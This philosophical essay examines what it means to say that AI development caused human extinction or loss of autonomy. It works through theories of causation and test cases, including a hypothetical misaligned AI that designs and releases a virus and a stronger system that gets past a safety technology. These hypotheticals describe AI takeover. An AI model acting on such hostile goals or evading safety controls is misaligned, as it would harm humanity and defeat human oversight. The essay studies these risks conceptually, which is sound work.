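# Causal responsibility for catastrophe: what it means to say that developing AI caused human extinction or loss of autonomy

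## The claim that AI would destroy humanity, and the causal claim inside it

Something is causally responsible for an outcome when it is one of the outcome's causes. A storm, a broken sluice gate or an engineer who forgot to close the gate can be causally responsible for a flood, and calling any of them so implies nothing about what anyone intended, knew or deserves. The idea matters to the debate over artificial intelligence (AI) because the most serious claim in that debate is causal. People who call AI an existential threat think that sufficiently capable systems would destroy humanity, and to destroy something is to cause its end. Much of their writing concerns how capable the systems might become and what goals they might have, but they rarely define what they mean by "cause".

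### The two-premise argument

Three philosophers, Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, put the claim in a form short enough to take apart. The journal *Philosophy of AI* published their paper in 2025, along with commentaries from critics and a reply. The argument has two premises:

1. AI systems will keep improving until they become extremely powerful.
2. If AI systems become extremely powerful, they will go on to destroy humanity.

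It follows that AI systems will destroy humanity. The authors don't assert this outright, but use the argument to make anyone who expects humanity to survive say which premise fails, and how. Premise one fails if the science proves too hard, or if humanity bans the research. Premise two fails if the systems' own goals keep them from destroying humanity, or if people can reliably detect and disable any system that would. The authors call these possibilities survival stories, and they later estimate the probability of doom by multiplying the chances that each one fails.

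"Destroy humanity" covers more than killing everyone. The authors distinguish four outcomes and count three of them as humanity not surviving.

| Outcome | What happens | Does humanity survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Human life ends completely | No |
| Near-extinction | The human population shrinks drastically over thousands of years | No |
| Loss of autonomy | AI systems become so dominant that people can no longer make meaningful choices or control their destiny | No |
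| Loss of control | AI systems hold political control, but may leave people a good deal of autonomy in their personal lives | Yes |

Loss of autonomy is the odd entry, since its definition already names AI as the dominant party, whereas extinction could come from anything.

Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics who wrote one of the commentaries, objects that the list leaves out wellbeing. She argues that AI systems might compete with people for resources and leave human lives so poor, on average, that the result is as bad as extinction. In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues concede that their definition omits this case, but they treat the boundary as a matter of which concepts are more useful. They also doubt that the case is likely, because competition that pushed people down to subsistence would probably push them below it. The original paper also invites readers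 to substitute their own terms, but warns that a stricter notion of doom has a lower probability.

The time frame is a few thousand years, far longer than the decades over which people usually argue about AI. "Extremely powerful" means having the capabilities required to threaten humanity's survival, with no set level of intelligence or test score. Cappelen and colleagues point out that systems of roughly human ability could qualify by sheer number, if millions of them ran large parts of the economy and the weapons systems. In the reply, they go further and imagine relatively weak systems that lead to human extinction over hundreds of years. Those also count as extremely powerful, because they were powerful enough to cause extinction given that much time.

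In that last case, nobody who inspected the systems beforehand would have called them extremely powerful. They count as extremely powerful because of what they caused, so we have to settle the causal question before we can say whether premise one was true.

### Where the causal claim comes in

Suppose engineers build extremely powerful AI in 2050. It runs power grids and designs medicines without causing harm. In 3100 an asteroid kills everyone. Read as a bare if-then statement, "if AI becomes extremely powerful, humanity will not survive" is true, because AI became extremely powerful and humanity did not survive. But the asteroid destroyed humanity, not AI, and it would have done so even if nobody had ever built AI.

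Over a few thousand years, a coincidence like this could realistically happen. The paper mentions nuclear war and pandemics as other threats that humanity has to outlast. The causal claim can also fail when the connection is not accidental. For example, hostility between two rival states might drive each of them to build powerful AI and, quite separately, drive them into a nuclear war in which the AI plays no part. The hostility would explain why the AI and the war occurred together, but the AI would not have caused the war.

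So premise two has to mean more than that humanity's destruction follows the development of powerful AI. Rory Svarc spells this out in *Defending Alignment*, another of the commentaries. On his reading, AI destroys humanity if and only if people develop extremely powerful AI systems and the development of those systems is, in some non-trivial way, causally responsible for extinction, near-extinction or loss of autonomy. Svarc takes some minimal version of causal responsibility to be implicit in Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's claim that the systems will "go on to" destroy humanity, though he says in a footnote that they never use the phrase.

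He is surely right that there is a causal claim here, though "go on to" is an odd place to find it. The asteroid case fits the order in time that those words describe, but fails to satisfy the verb "destroy".

Svarc's definition also changes the cause of humanity's destruction from AI *systems*, as in the premise, to the *development* of those systems. Developing AI is something people do, with money, chips and government permission, and it can have effects that don't come from anything an AI system does. If one state bombed another to stop it from finishing a powerful system, and finished its own just before the war killed everyone, AI development would have helped to end humanity while the systems sat idle. That may well count as destruction by AI under Svarc's definition, but it fits poorly with the wording of the premise. His first condition still rules out some disasters caused by AI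 development. Cappelen and colleagues mention the possibility that AI racing leads the United States and China into nuclear conflict without powerful AI ever being developed. They treat this as a way of failing to survive that their paper does not cover. The race would be a cause of the disaster, but premise one would be false.

The paper defines P(doom), the probability of doom, in two ways. Early on, it is the probability that AI systems destroy humanity, but in the section that calculates it, it is the probability that humanity will not survive. The possibility of an asteroid strike adds to the second probability but not to the first. The paper acknowledges that the two can differ and suggests taking the overall probability of destruction and subtracting the probability that something other than AI destroys humanity. The arithmetic is sound, but it requires first sorting the possible endings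 into those due to AI and those due to something else, which raises the same causal question again.

Cappelen and colleagues expressly do not consider exactly how AI would destroy humanity, whether through military weapons, an engineered virus, gradual economic disempowerment or some other means. This is reasonable for a paper about survival, but because its conclusion has to hold whatever the mechanism, its notion of causing has to fit every mechanism. That notion cannot require an AI system to perform a killing act, because gradual economic disempowerment may involve no such act. It also cannot require a plan or a single moment at which things went wrong.

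Misuse is the first case that is hard to classify. If a terrorist group destroys humanity with the help of an AI system, the authors count this as destruction by AI. They concede in a footnote that it could also be attributed to another cause, and that this description is more natural when a weak system gave a small boost to an already very powerful group. They add that the classification makes little difference to their analysis, because their model can include catastrophes from other sources. That is correct for the total risk to humanity, but the claim that *AI* is the threat depends mostly on how such cases are classified.

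### Four senses of "responsible"

The word "responsible" can mislead, because in ordinary speech it often means "to blame". *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) separates four senses of the word, following the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart.

Marta has agreed to look after a neighbour's flat. She fills a watering can at the kitchen sink, takes a phone call and leaves with the tap running. The sink's overflow is blocked. By evening the water has come through the ceiling of the flat below and ruined a piano.

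Marta is *causally* responsible for the ruined piano because her leaving the tap on was a cause of it. The blocked overflow was another cause. For Porter and colleagues, being *a* cause is enough for causal responsibility, so they don't have to argue about which cause was most important. They allow that events and facts can be causes, as well as people and machines.

*Role* responsibility consists of the tasks and duties that come with a position. Marta had it from the moment she took the keys, and would have had it even if nothing had gone wrong all week. Lagnado and Gerstenberg, who study how people assign responsibility, describe the causal sense as backward-looking, about what someone contributed, and the role sense as forward-looking, about what someone is expected to do.

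*Legal* liability requires more. Under the common law of negligence, as Porter and colleagues set it out, the piano's owner would have to show that Marta owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the damage, and that the damage fell within the scope of the duty.

*Moral* responsibility has two stages. The damage to the piano is attributable to Marta if she was a cause of it, could have chosen otherwise and could reasonably have foreseen what would happen. She is accountable for the damage if she also failed to take the care that people owe one another, and it is then appropriate to resent her or demand an apology. If she had fainted at the sink, she would still have been a cause of the flood, but nobody could fairly blame her.

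The blocked overflow is responsible only in the causal sense. *Philosophical Disquisitions* (2011), a blog that summarised the philosopher Nicole Vincent's scheme, argues against calling that sense a mere metaphor, as some writers would like to, because causal judgements help decide when the other kinds of responsibility apply. Vincent's *A Structured Taxonomy of Responsibility Concepts* distinguishes six concepts where Porter and colleagues have four. Her six include the capacities a person needs in order to be responsible at all, and responsibility as a virtue of character. In both schemes, other kinds of responsibility depend on causal responsibility. George Ashwin's encyclopedia-style entry *Causal Responsibility* explains that, for Vincent, responsibility for an outcome requires causal responsibility, and legal liability requires responsibility for the outcome.

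Porter and colleagues hold that AI systems cannot be liable or morally responsible for anything, because no legal system treats them as persons and they cannot choose to act otherwise than they do. Others may dispute this, especially about future systems, but the argument about destruction doesn't depend on it. An AI system with no more moral standing than a blocked overflow could still be causally responsible for the end of humanity. Saying that AI caused the end doesn't excuse its makers, who may also be causes and can meet the further conditions for blame.

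People do conflate the senses, and this has practical effects. Porter and colleagues cite guidance in which NHS England tells investigators of patient safety incidents to avoid the word "cause" altogether because it is so strongly associated with blame. Cappelen and colleagues expect a similar problem after AI accidents. They argue that an accident could move governments to ban further AI research only if an AI system had clearly caused it, and that people will always be tempted to attribute it to human error. In the causal sense the two explanations are compatible, just as Marta's error and the blocked overflow both ruined the piano.

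### Counterfactual dependence and probability-raising

On the most familiar account, called counterfactual dependence, one thing causes another if the second would not have occurred without the first. Lawyers call this the but-for test. Ashwin puts it in terms of action, asking whether changing what the agent did would have prevented the outcome. Marta's leaving the tap on counts as a cause of the flood because there would have been no flood if she hadn't left it on.

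The test works well in the cases that the bare if-then statement got wrong. The asteroid would still hit without the AI of 2050, and the two rival states, as the story goes, would still fight their nuclear war without their AI. By this test, neither outcome depends on AI.

The but-for test is also easy to pass. Cappelen and colleagues describe a scenario in which a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody halts AI development, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. They use the scenario to show that safety research may have a hidden downside. If the loss of the city would have led to a lasting ban, then humanity's destruction depended on both the safety technology and the 2040 system. Both pass the but-for test, although few people would say that the safety technology destroyed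 humanity.

A second answer is that a cause raises the probability of its effect. Write *D* for the destruction of humanity and *A* for the development of extremely powerful AI. Then *A* raises the probability of *D* when

P(*D* | *A*) > P(*D* | not-*A*)

The causal claim means that destruction is more likely if people develop the AI than if they don't. The comparison has to hold the rest of the situation fixed. The hostility between the two states makes both AI and war more likely, so AI would otherwise look like a cause of the war, just as a falling barometer would look like a cause of storms.

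Probability-raising suits risk because it allows for causes that don't guarantee their effects. Smoking raises the chance of lung cancer, although most smokers never get it. But the condition alone is easy to meet. Cappelen and colleagues point out in a footnote to their reply that no one does everything possible to prevent accidents, so everyone is always allowing them in the broad sense of raising their chance.

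The two answers can also differ. Suppose that in the flat, the overflow was clear and drained the water from the running tap, but a pipe burst inside the wall and flooded the piano. Leaving the tap on had raised the probability of a flood, and a flood occurred, but the tap did not cause it.

*Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) gives a case of disagreement in the other direction, where a catastrophe depends on an act that did not make it foreseeably more likely. Someone helps a stranger across the road. The small delay affects which people are later born, and through them leads to a permanent totalitarian takeover a century later. The takeover would not have happened without the help. But nothing known beforehand made helping more dangerous than walking past, and Greaves observes that declining to help might equally have led to a catastrophe by some other unpredictable route.

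A footnote in the paper mentions a further complication: advanced AI may increase the chance that AI destroys humanity while reducing the chance that anything else does, for instance by helping to stop pandemics. As an invented example, suppose that without AI humanity has a 20 per cent chance of perishing within the time frame. With AI, the chance of perishing from other causes falls to 5 per cent, but there is a 10 per cent chance that AI destroys humanity. Developing AI has then lowered the total probability of destruction to 15 per cent, even though AI is the cause in two thirds of the futures in which humanity perishes. Someone who asks only whether AI makes humanity's end more likely will answer no and overlook AI's role in those futures.

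### Kinds of event and single events

"AI causes extinction" can be a claim about kinds of event or about a single event. "Smoking causes lung cancer" is about smoking and cancer in general, while "Smoking caused Harold's cancer" is about one man's tumour. The general claim can be true while the one about Harold is false, if he smoked but asbestos caused his cancer. A claim about a single event can also be true without a matching general truth, as with the stranger at the kerb, since helping people across roads does not generally cause totalitarianism.

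Researchers establish the claim about kinds by comparing rates among large numbers of smokers and non-smokers, and probability-raising is the natural way to express what they find. Establishing the claim about Harold requires his history, and the natural question is what would have happened to him if he had never smoked. Philosophers disagree about exactly how the two kinds of claim are related, but knowing the first isn't enough to establish the second.

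The conclusion of the two-premise argument, that AI systems will destroy humanity, concerns a single event, and extinction can happen at most once. The reasons for premise two are general. Cappelen and colleagues argue that the goals of powerful systems can be expected to conflict with human goals, because resources are scarce and humanity plans to control AI, and that no safety mechanism is likely to be reliable enough to restrain arbitrarily powerful systems. These reasons concern what such AI would tend to cause. They can make a particular catastrophe more or less likely, but they don't establish whether AI will have been a cause of humanity's end, if that end comes. There are also no rates of catastrophe to compare, because no one has observed many civilisations that developed extremely powerful AI and many that didn't.

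The single event also lies in the future. Investigators usually judge what caused a particular outcome after it has happened, when they can examine the evidence. To claim that AI would destroy humanity is to make that judgement in advance, while the mechanism is still unspecified. There may be no survivors to judge it afterwards, and any survivors could be unsure what they had lived through. Similarly, Greaves notes that an observer soon after a totalitarian takeover cannot be certain that the regime is permanent, and so cannot be certain that most of the value of humanity's future is gone. People who had just lost their autonomy to AI systems might be in the same position.

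Someone who gives a probability that AI will destroy humanity is therefore uncertain about both whether humanity will end within the time frame and whether AI will be causally responsible for that end. More evidence about AI capabilities helps with the first question, but it helps with the second only once there is a standard for causal responsibility, and the standards considered so far are too loose. Under an unrestricted but-for test, the safety technology and the stranger at the kerb are causally responsible, and if any slight rise in probability is enough, so is nearly everyone. A standard could also be too strict. If "AI destroyed humanity" required a complete account of who and what contributed, and in what proportion, nobody would be in a position to predict it without knowing the mechanism. This leaves open how much causal responsibility the argument requires.

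## What makes causal responsibility non-trivial

Suppose that in 2060 a misaligned AI system, one whose goals conflict with those of its builders, kills everyone. If nobody had invented the transistor, no computer would have been powerful enough to run the system. If Alan Turing had never been born, other people would probably have worked out the theory of computation, but history since 1912 would have gone differently enough that nobody would have built this particular system. Without oxygen in the air, humans would not have existed. So the transistor, Turing's birth and oxygen all pass the but-for test for human extinction.

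A failed attempt at prevention can pass too, as the safety technology did. *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025), another commentary on *AI Survival Stories*, adds the case of an attempted research ban that fails to stop powerful AI but leaves people less able to control it.

If a cause needs only to pass the but-for test, "AI destroyed humanity" is about as informative as "oxygen destroyed humanity". Svarc presumably wrote "in some non-trivial way" to exclude that reading, but he doesn't explain what makes a cause non-trivial. Leonard Dung (2025) also leaves the question open in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, where he defines "AI doom" as an existential catastrophe caused by AI and then turns to estimating its probability. Grossi thinks any story of doom is likely to have no specific root cause. That is a good reason not to require too much of a cause, but it doesn't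 establish the minimum requirement.

### Causes and background conditions

Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, uses the example of a house fire to show that an earlier event can cause a later one without being necessary or sufficient for it. Investigators conclude that a short circuit caused the fire. The short circuit wasn't necessary, because an overturned oil stove could also have set the house alight, and it wasn't sufficient, because the fire also needed flammable material nearby and the absence of a working sprinkler. According to Mackie, the investigators mean that the short circuit and these other conditions were together enough for a fire, and that the other conditions would not have been enough without the short circuit.

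He called such a factor an INUS condition: an *insufficient* but *necessary* part of a condition that is itself *unnecessary* but *sufficient* for the result. Applied to the AI catastrophe, let *D* be the destruction of humanity, *A* the development of the misaligned system, *X* everything else that had to be in place for that system to succeed, and *Y* all the other ways in which humanity could have ended. Then

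*D* occurs if and only if (*A* and *X*) or *Y*

*A* is an INUS condition of *D* because *A* and *X* are sufficient for *D* together but not separately. For *A* to have caused *D* on a particular occasion, Mackie also requires that *A* and *X* were both present and that none of the alternatives in *Y* was. The last requirement is a problem when there is a backup cause.

The difficulty is that the formula stays true if we swap the AI system, which is *A*, with oxygen, which is part of *X*. The transistor could also take the place of *A*. *INUS Analysis of Causation* (2004), a set of notes for a philosophy course, summarises Mackie's view as the claim that a cause is *at least* an INUS condition, but this minimum requirement excludes very little.

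Mackie excluded background conditions such as oxygen by using the idea of a causal field, the background against which someone looks for a cause. If a doctor asks why a man has skin cancer now when he didn't before, the field is the man's life, and the answer might be his exposure to radiation. If the doctor asks why he has it when other men exposed to the same radiation don't, the exposure is part of the background, and the answer has to be something else about him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* praises Mackie's account for this insight in particular.

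A causal field excludes trivial causes such as oxygen, but someone has to choose the field first, and that choice affects which causes are excluded. If we ask why humanity ended in 2060 and not in 2010, neither oxygen nor the transistor can be the answer, since both existed in 2010. But if we ask why humanity ended when it could have gone on forever with clockwork and steam, the transistor is a very good answer.

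The philosopher David Lewis thought there was no deeper distinction between causes and conditions to find. In *Causal Explanation*, he describes a car crash that resulted from an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver, a blind corner and an approaching car. One person may blame the tyre, another the drink and a third the upbringing that made the driver reckless. In Lewis's view, the causal history includes all of these, and the three people disagree only about which part of it matters for their purposes. Lewis (1973), in *Causation*, had already set aside the habit of calling one factor "the" cause and the rest mere conditions, which he described as "invidious discrimination". On his analysis, one event causes another if the second depends counterfactually on the first, or if a chain of such dependences links them, and each link in the chain is equally a cause.

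Lewis also counted absences as causes, which makes the list longer still. Baltimore (2011) discusses the standard example, a plant that dies because the gardener didn't water it. The plant would also have lived if any passer-by had watered it, but common sense treats only the gardener's omission as a cause and everyone else's as background. The obvious difference is that watering the plant was the gardener's job. Similarly, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say in their reply to critics that the morally relevant sense of *allowing* an accident applies mainly to people whom we ordinarily expect to help and who know that they could have prevented it. This may be the right way to think about allowing, but it would be a poor way to define causal responsibility for AI, because whether AI ended humanity shouldn't depend on whose job it was to stop it.

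If Lewis is right, oxygen is as much a cause as any other, and a non-trivial cause is one that also meets some further condition. Lewis saw the need for such a condition. In a 1986 postscript to *Causation*, he considers a strong letter of recommendation that wins someone a job. The letter affects which people are later born, as the help given to the stranger at the kerb does. Their eventual deaths depend on the letter, but its writer hasn't killed anyone. Lewis suggested that killing means causing a death through a chain that doesn't depend on a great many coincidences, and "destroy" seems to require the same kind of chain.

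### Five test cases

What the further condition should be is easier to judge with definite cases. In each of these, humanity fails to survive.

1. *The transistor.* Physicists at Bell Laboratories build the first working transistor in 1947. In 2060 a misaligned AI system destroys humanity. The candidate cause is the invention of the transistor.
2. *The pathogen.* A misaligned AI system designs a virus, has a laboratory produce it and releases it. Everyone dies. In this case and those that follow, the candidate cause is AI development.
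3. *The asteroid.* Extremely powerful AI exists and does no harm. An asteroid that nobody could have deflected kills everyone.
4. *The late vaccine.* A natural virus is driving humanity to extinction. An AI system that runs the supply chain sends a shipment to the wrong depot, and the vaccine arrives a day late. By extraordinary bad luck, that was the day on which the last group large enough to rebuild the population became infected.
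5. *The emissions.* A climate disaster reduces humanity to a dwindling remnant. Data centres running AI produced a tiny part of the greenhouse gases, but the total passed a tipping point by even less than that part.

The pathogen case should count as non-trivial AI causation, and the asteroid case shouldn't count as AI causation at all. In the remaining cases, the candidate cause passes the but-for test, but few people would say that the transistor or AI destroyed humanity. Readers who disagree about the vaccine or the emissions can still use the cases to see what each condition does.

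### A more than negligible rise in probability

The simplest further condition concerns size. A non-trivial cause would be one that raises the probability of its effect by more than some small amount, ε:

P(*D* | *A*) − P(*D* | not-*A*) > ε

As before, the comparison has to keep the rest of the situation the same. The formula uses a difference because a ratio would make doubling a one-in-a-billion risk look like a large change, when it adds only one in a billion to the probability.

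The result depends on when one judges the probability. On the morning the lorry sets off for the wrong depot, the delay raises the chance of extinction enormously. Years earlier, when engineers were developing the scheduling system, the chance that it would cause extinction by misdirecting a lorry was close to zero. The condition excludes the vaccine case only if it uses the earlier probability, so it has to refer to the time of development. This is the probability a well-informed observer would have given at that time, knowing what the system could do and what its goals were, but not how later accidents would turn out. The observer can be hypothetical, and the developers may have had no idea of the danger.

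AI might also prevent catastrophes, which complicates the comparison. In the earlier invented example, AI added a 10 per cent chance that it would destroy humanity but still lowered the total risk, so by this formula it would never count as a cause. The philosopher Germund Hesslow described a medical case with the same structure in 1976. Contraceptive pills can cause thrombosis, but so can pregnancy, which the pills prevent. The pills may lower a woman's overall risk of thrombosis and still give her a clot. Christopher Hitchcock later distinguished the *net* effect of such a cause from its *component* effect along one path. The component effect is the relevant one when asking what destroyed humanity, and in the AI example it is 10 percentage points regardless of how many pandemics AI prevents.

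We also have to decide how much AI development to treat as a single cause. Vredenburgh points out that each choice to develop or deploy a slightly more advanced system adds very little to the risk of extinction, although the choices together may add a great deal. Cappelen and colleagues reply that one year's development also raises the risk in later years, because society comes to depend on AI and finds it harder to stop. Their reply makes a year of development look more significant, but it has much less bearing on one engineer's work on a single afternoon. Premise two is about extremely powerful AI, so the cause to assess is the development of that AI as a whole, rather than one product or one afternoon's work.

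With these adjustments, the pathogen case passes the test. The asteroid case fails because developing AI doesn't make an asteroid strike more likely. The late vaccine and emissions cases fail because the rise in the probability of catastrophe was tiny when the system was being developed.

The transistor is a problem for any test of causal responsibility based on raising the chance of catastrophe. Without transistors, the chance of an AI catastrophe would be close to zero, so anyone who now puts it at 10 per cent has to conclude that the transistor raised it by nearly 10 points. Bell Laboratories arguably made less difference than this, because Herbert Mataré and Heinrich Welker independently built a transistor in Paris in 1948, but this objection only changes the comparison from "no transistor" to "a transistor one year later".

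### A path through AI's capabilities

Another approach is to look at how the harm comes about. The virus kills people because the AI system was able to design it. The data centres warm the atmosphere because they use electricity, and would have warmed it just as much if they had used that electricity to generate random numbers. This suggests that AI development is non-trivially responsible only if some causal path from it to the catastrophe runs through what AI systems can do, or through what people do because of those capabilities.

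The condition for causal responsibility has to include actions people take because of an AI system's capabilities. For example, terrorists might follow its instructions for making a weapon, or officials might hand their decisions to it because it makes better ones than they do. Otherwise, no catastrophe that came about through misuse or gradual disempowerment could count as caused by developing AI.

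However, it makes the emissions case less clear. Companies build data centres because AI is useful, so one could argue that they burn gas because of AI's capabilities. The natural answer is to distinguish using, relying on or reacting to a capability from supplying the power and hardware it needs. The distinction seems fair, although someone who thinks of the AI industry as a single enterprise may not accept it.

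The late vaccine counts under this condition because the system misrouted a lorry while running the supply chain. The asteroid doesn't, because no path connects it to AI. The transistor counts too, because its path to the catastrophe runs through AI's capabilities just as AI development's does, and this is an awkward result. The condition can sort the routes from AI development to disaster, but not the earlier events that led to AI development.

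### Stability, specificity and proportionality

The philosopher of science James Woodward asked in a 2010 paper why biologists treat some causes as more important than others when the effect depends on all of them. He discussed three features that causal relationships can have to different degrees.

A causal relationship is *stable* if it still holds when the surrounding circumstances change. In the pathogen case, the outcome depends on the AI across a wide range of circumstances, because a system trying to kill everyone would have found another laboratory if the first had been closed. The late vaccine's effect was less stable, since it mattered only because of a particular lorry, day and group of survivors.

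A cause has *specificity* to the extent that it gives fine control over its effect. Woodward contrasts a radio's tuning dial with its on-off switch. Both affect what you hear, but only the dial lets you choose between stations. Oxygen is like the switch, since removing it would kill everyone but small changes to it make little difference to how history goes. An AI system's goals are more like the dial, because different goals would have led to a different catastrophe or to no catastrophe.

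Stephen Yablo introduced *proportionality*, the requirement that a cause be described neither too narrowly nor too broadly for its effect, in a 1992 paper on how the mind affects the body. Suppose a pigeon has learned to peck at red things, and it pecks at a scarlet triangle. The proportional cause is the triangle's being *red*. Its being *scarlet* is too narrow, because the pigeon would also have pecked at crimson, and its being *coloured* is too broad, because the pigeon would have ignored blue. For the pathogen, "a misaligned system that could design viruses" is about right, whereas "the version of the model that was running on Tuesday" is too narrow. "The transistor" is much too broad, since it covers every possible history with transistors in it, including those in which people used them only for harmless things such as portable radios.

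These criteria come closest to giving the intended verdicts. The pathogen does well on all of them. The late vaccine does badly, as does the transistor, because whether it led to an AI catastrophe depended on a century of other people's decisions. In the asteroid case there is no dependence to assess. The emissions get a mixed result. Their effect is very stable, since a tonne of carbon dioxide causes much the same warming whoever emits it. But the proportional cause of the disaster is the total amount emitted, and any other source of the same size as the data centres would have had the same effect.

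Even so, they would be awkward as a definition. Woodward used them to explain differences among causes and set no cut-off. A genuine AI catastrophe could also happen by a fragile route. Suppose that a misaligned system has only one plan for killing everyone, that the plan works only if a particular guard is asleep, and that the guard happens to be asleep. The outcome depended on a coincidence, but nobody would deny that the AI destroyed humanity.

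The probability condition handles this better, because it already takes some account of stability. If *b* stands for each possible set of surrounding circumstances, and AI development doesn't affect which of them holds, then

P(*D* | *A*) − P(*D* | not-*A*) = Σ P(*b*) × [P(*D* | *A*, *b*) − P(*D* | not-*A*, *b*)]

The total rise in probability is the average of the rises in each circumstance, weighted by how likely that circumstance is. Both routes depend on luck, but to very different degrees. If AI makes a decisive difference only in circumstances with a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring, as with the lost lorry, it raises the probability by one in a billion. If the guard sleeps through one shift in ten, AI raises the probability by 10 percentage points.

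### Harm within the risk

Courts have long had to limit liability for remote causes, because otherwise one careless act could make someone liable for everything that followed. As Porter and colleagues noted, the damage has to fall within the scope of the duty. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful. The usual illustration is a man who hands a loaded gun to a child, who drops it and breaks someone's toe. The injury wouldn't have happened if the man had kept the gun, but he isn't liable for it, because his act was wrongful due to the risk that the child would shoot someone.

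To apply this to AI, we have to ask what makes developing it dangerous. One obvious danger is that a powerful system will act against human interests, as happens in the pathogen case. An asteroid strike isn't among the dangers of AI. The inventors of the transistor also didn't create any recognisable risk of this kind when they made a small amplifier.

The other cases are a problem because both harms fall within the risk, however small a part AI played. Misdirected deliveries are an obvious worry before automating a medical supply chain, and emissions are a familiar harm from data centres.

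The rule is also poorly suited to a purely causal question, because it starts from conduct that was wrongful for creating a risk that a careful person would have avoided. If an AI system ended humanity in a way that nobody could have foreseen, the developers might escape liability even though the system caused the extinction. The rule's result also depends on how broadly one describes the risk. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, a Scottish case that the House of Lords decided in 1963, a boy suffered burns when a paraffin lamp fell into a manhole and exploded. The boy won because the judges described the danger as burns from the lamp, which were foreseeable, rather than as an explosion, which was not.

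The useful part of the rule is its focus on the kind of danger involved, which the capability condition already covers without requiring a judgment about what anyone should have foreseen.

### The verdicts compared

The table gives the result of each condition on its own, with a final column for the working definition set out below.

| Case | Rise in probability | Path through capabilities | Woodward's criteria | Harm within the risk | Working definition |
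|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor | Counts | Counts | Does not count | Does not count | Does not count |
| Pathogen | Counts | Counts | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Asteroid | Does not count | Does not count | Does not count | Does not count | Does not count |
| Late vaccine | Does not count | Counts | Does not count | Counts | Does not count |
| Emissions | Does not count | Probably does not count | Mixed | Counts | Does not count |

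The probability and capability conditions work better together than separately, because requiring both excludes the late vaccine and the emissions. The transistor still meets both, but the claim is about AI development, which doesn't include the transistor.

The transistor was also a cause of the catastrophe, as Lewis would say. Requiring a path through AI's capabilities and a real increase in risk excludes it by definition, which may look like cheating, but these requirements make calling AI a cause more informative than calling the transistor one. If AI meets them, we know how humanity ended and that the ending wasn't a fluke. We can't infer either from the fact that the transistor was a but-for cause.

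### A working definition

The following definition is new here and doesn't come from Svarc or any other author. AI development is non-trivially causally responsible for a catastrophe if and only if:

1. AI development is an actual cause of the catastrophe;
2. at least one path from AI development to the catastrophe runs through what the AI's capabilities do, or through what people do because of those capabilities; and
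3. along such paths, AI development raised the probability of the catastrophe by more than a negligible amount, judged when the development took place.

An "actual cause" is something that helped bring about the outcome, as opposed to something that merely could have. The but-for test can identify one in the five cases, but not when a backup cause would have produced the outcome anyway. *Notes on Chapter 1 of Mackie's The Cement of the Universe* records that Mackie met the same difficulty in his later book. He proposed there that a cause is necessary "in the circumstances" for its effect, and immediately had to admit problems with overdetermination, common causes and distinguishing causes from conditions.

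The first condition excludes the asteroid and the third excludes the late vaccine. To see why the second is needed, suppose that AI companies cool their data centres with a new chemical that has a one-in-ten chance of destroying the ozone layer. It does, and humanity dies out. AI development caused the catastrophe and considerably raised its probability, but the chemical would have done the same damage in a data centre that only stored photographs. The second condition excludes this case since, as with the emissions, supplying what the machines need to run doesn't count as acting because of what they can do.

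Under this definition, AI can be causally responsible for a catastrophe without being its sole cause or even its main one. People often take the claim that AI destroyed humanity to mean much more than this. A reckless company, a weak regulator and a war between two states could all be causes of the same catastrophe, and together they might matter more than the AI did. This weak requirement is an advantage, given Grossi's doubts about root causes.

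The definition also doesn't require intention, foresight or blame. A system with no goals of its own could meet all three conditions if generals relied on it to identify missile launches and it mistook a flock of geese for an attack. Its developers might have taken every reasonable precaution.

The mechanism can be unknown too. There has to be a causal path of the right kind, but nobody has to be able to describe it, just as one can expect a grandmaster to beat a beginner without being able to predict the moves. Svarc does ask for a concrete mechanism, but as evidence that the catastrophe will happen. He compares AI systems with nation-states, which also have goals that conflict with those of some people, and argues that a serious case for expecting states to destroy humanity would have to include one, such as nuclear weapons and the psychology of those who control them. Someone who can't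 describe any mechanism may have too little reason to believe that AI will destroy humanity, as Svarc thinks, and still understand what would make it true.

### Vagueness and the choice of contrast

One complaint is that "more than a negligible amount" is vague. It is unclear whether a rise of one in a thousand, or one in a million, would be negligible. Vredenburgh, drawing on the philosopher Johanna Thoma, describes a similar problem with the precautionary principle, the rule that one shouldn't choose a policy with a suitable likelihood of very serious harm. The threshold for "suitable" is probably vague, so even someone who knows that the risk is close to it can always say that one more AI system makes no difference.

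Jonathan Schaffer gave a more theoretical version of the complaint in *Contrastive Causation* (2005), arguing that causal claims involve four things rather than two. A full causal claim says that one thing *rather than some alternative* caused one outcome *rather than some other*. Suppose a patient takes half the prescribed dose of a medicine and dies. Taking half a dose rather than a full one may have caused the death, but taking half a dose rather than none certainly didn't if the medicine was helping. The question of whether taking half a dose caused the death has no answer until we know which comparison the speaker has in mind.

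The same is true of AI. Suppose one laboratory builds the system that destroys humanity, and a rival would have built much the same system six months later. The first laboratory's work raised the risk a great deal compared with a world in which nobody ever builds such a system, but hardly at all compared with a world in which the rival builds it. If the comparison is with the same laboratory building a safer system, the cause may be its carelessness rather than its decision to build extremely powerful AI.

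Schaffer's point is a reason to state the contrast, and the two-premise argument already provides one. The natural comparison for premise two is with the futures in which premise one fails, which Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne call plateaus. The outcomes to compare are whether or not humanity survives the next few thousand years. Whether humanity ends on one day rather than another is a different question. Whether one laboratory should stop while its rivals carry on is also a different question, because its stopping might make no difference even if AI development as a whole would destroy humanity.

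The boundary is vague, but the argument depends only on the clear cases. "Bald" is also vague, yet some people are clearly bald. Any sensible value of ε would include the pathogen and exclude the late vaccine. If most of the futures in which AI might destroy humanity resemble the pathogen case, moving the boundary a little will hardly change the probability that AI destroys humanity.

This defence would be much weaker if most cases were borderline. In a slow decline, people might hand over one decision after another for many reasons, only some of which involve what AI can do. Anyone who expects humanity to end that way can't set the unclear cases aside, because most of the probability lies in them.

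## When something else would have ended humanity anyway

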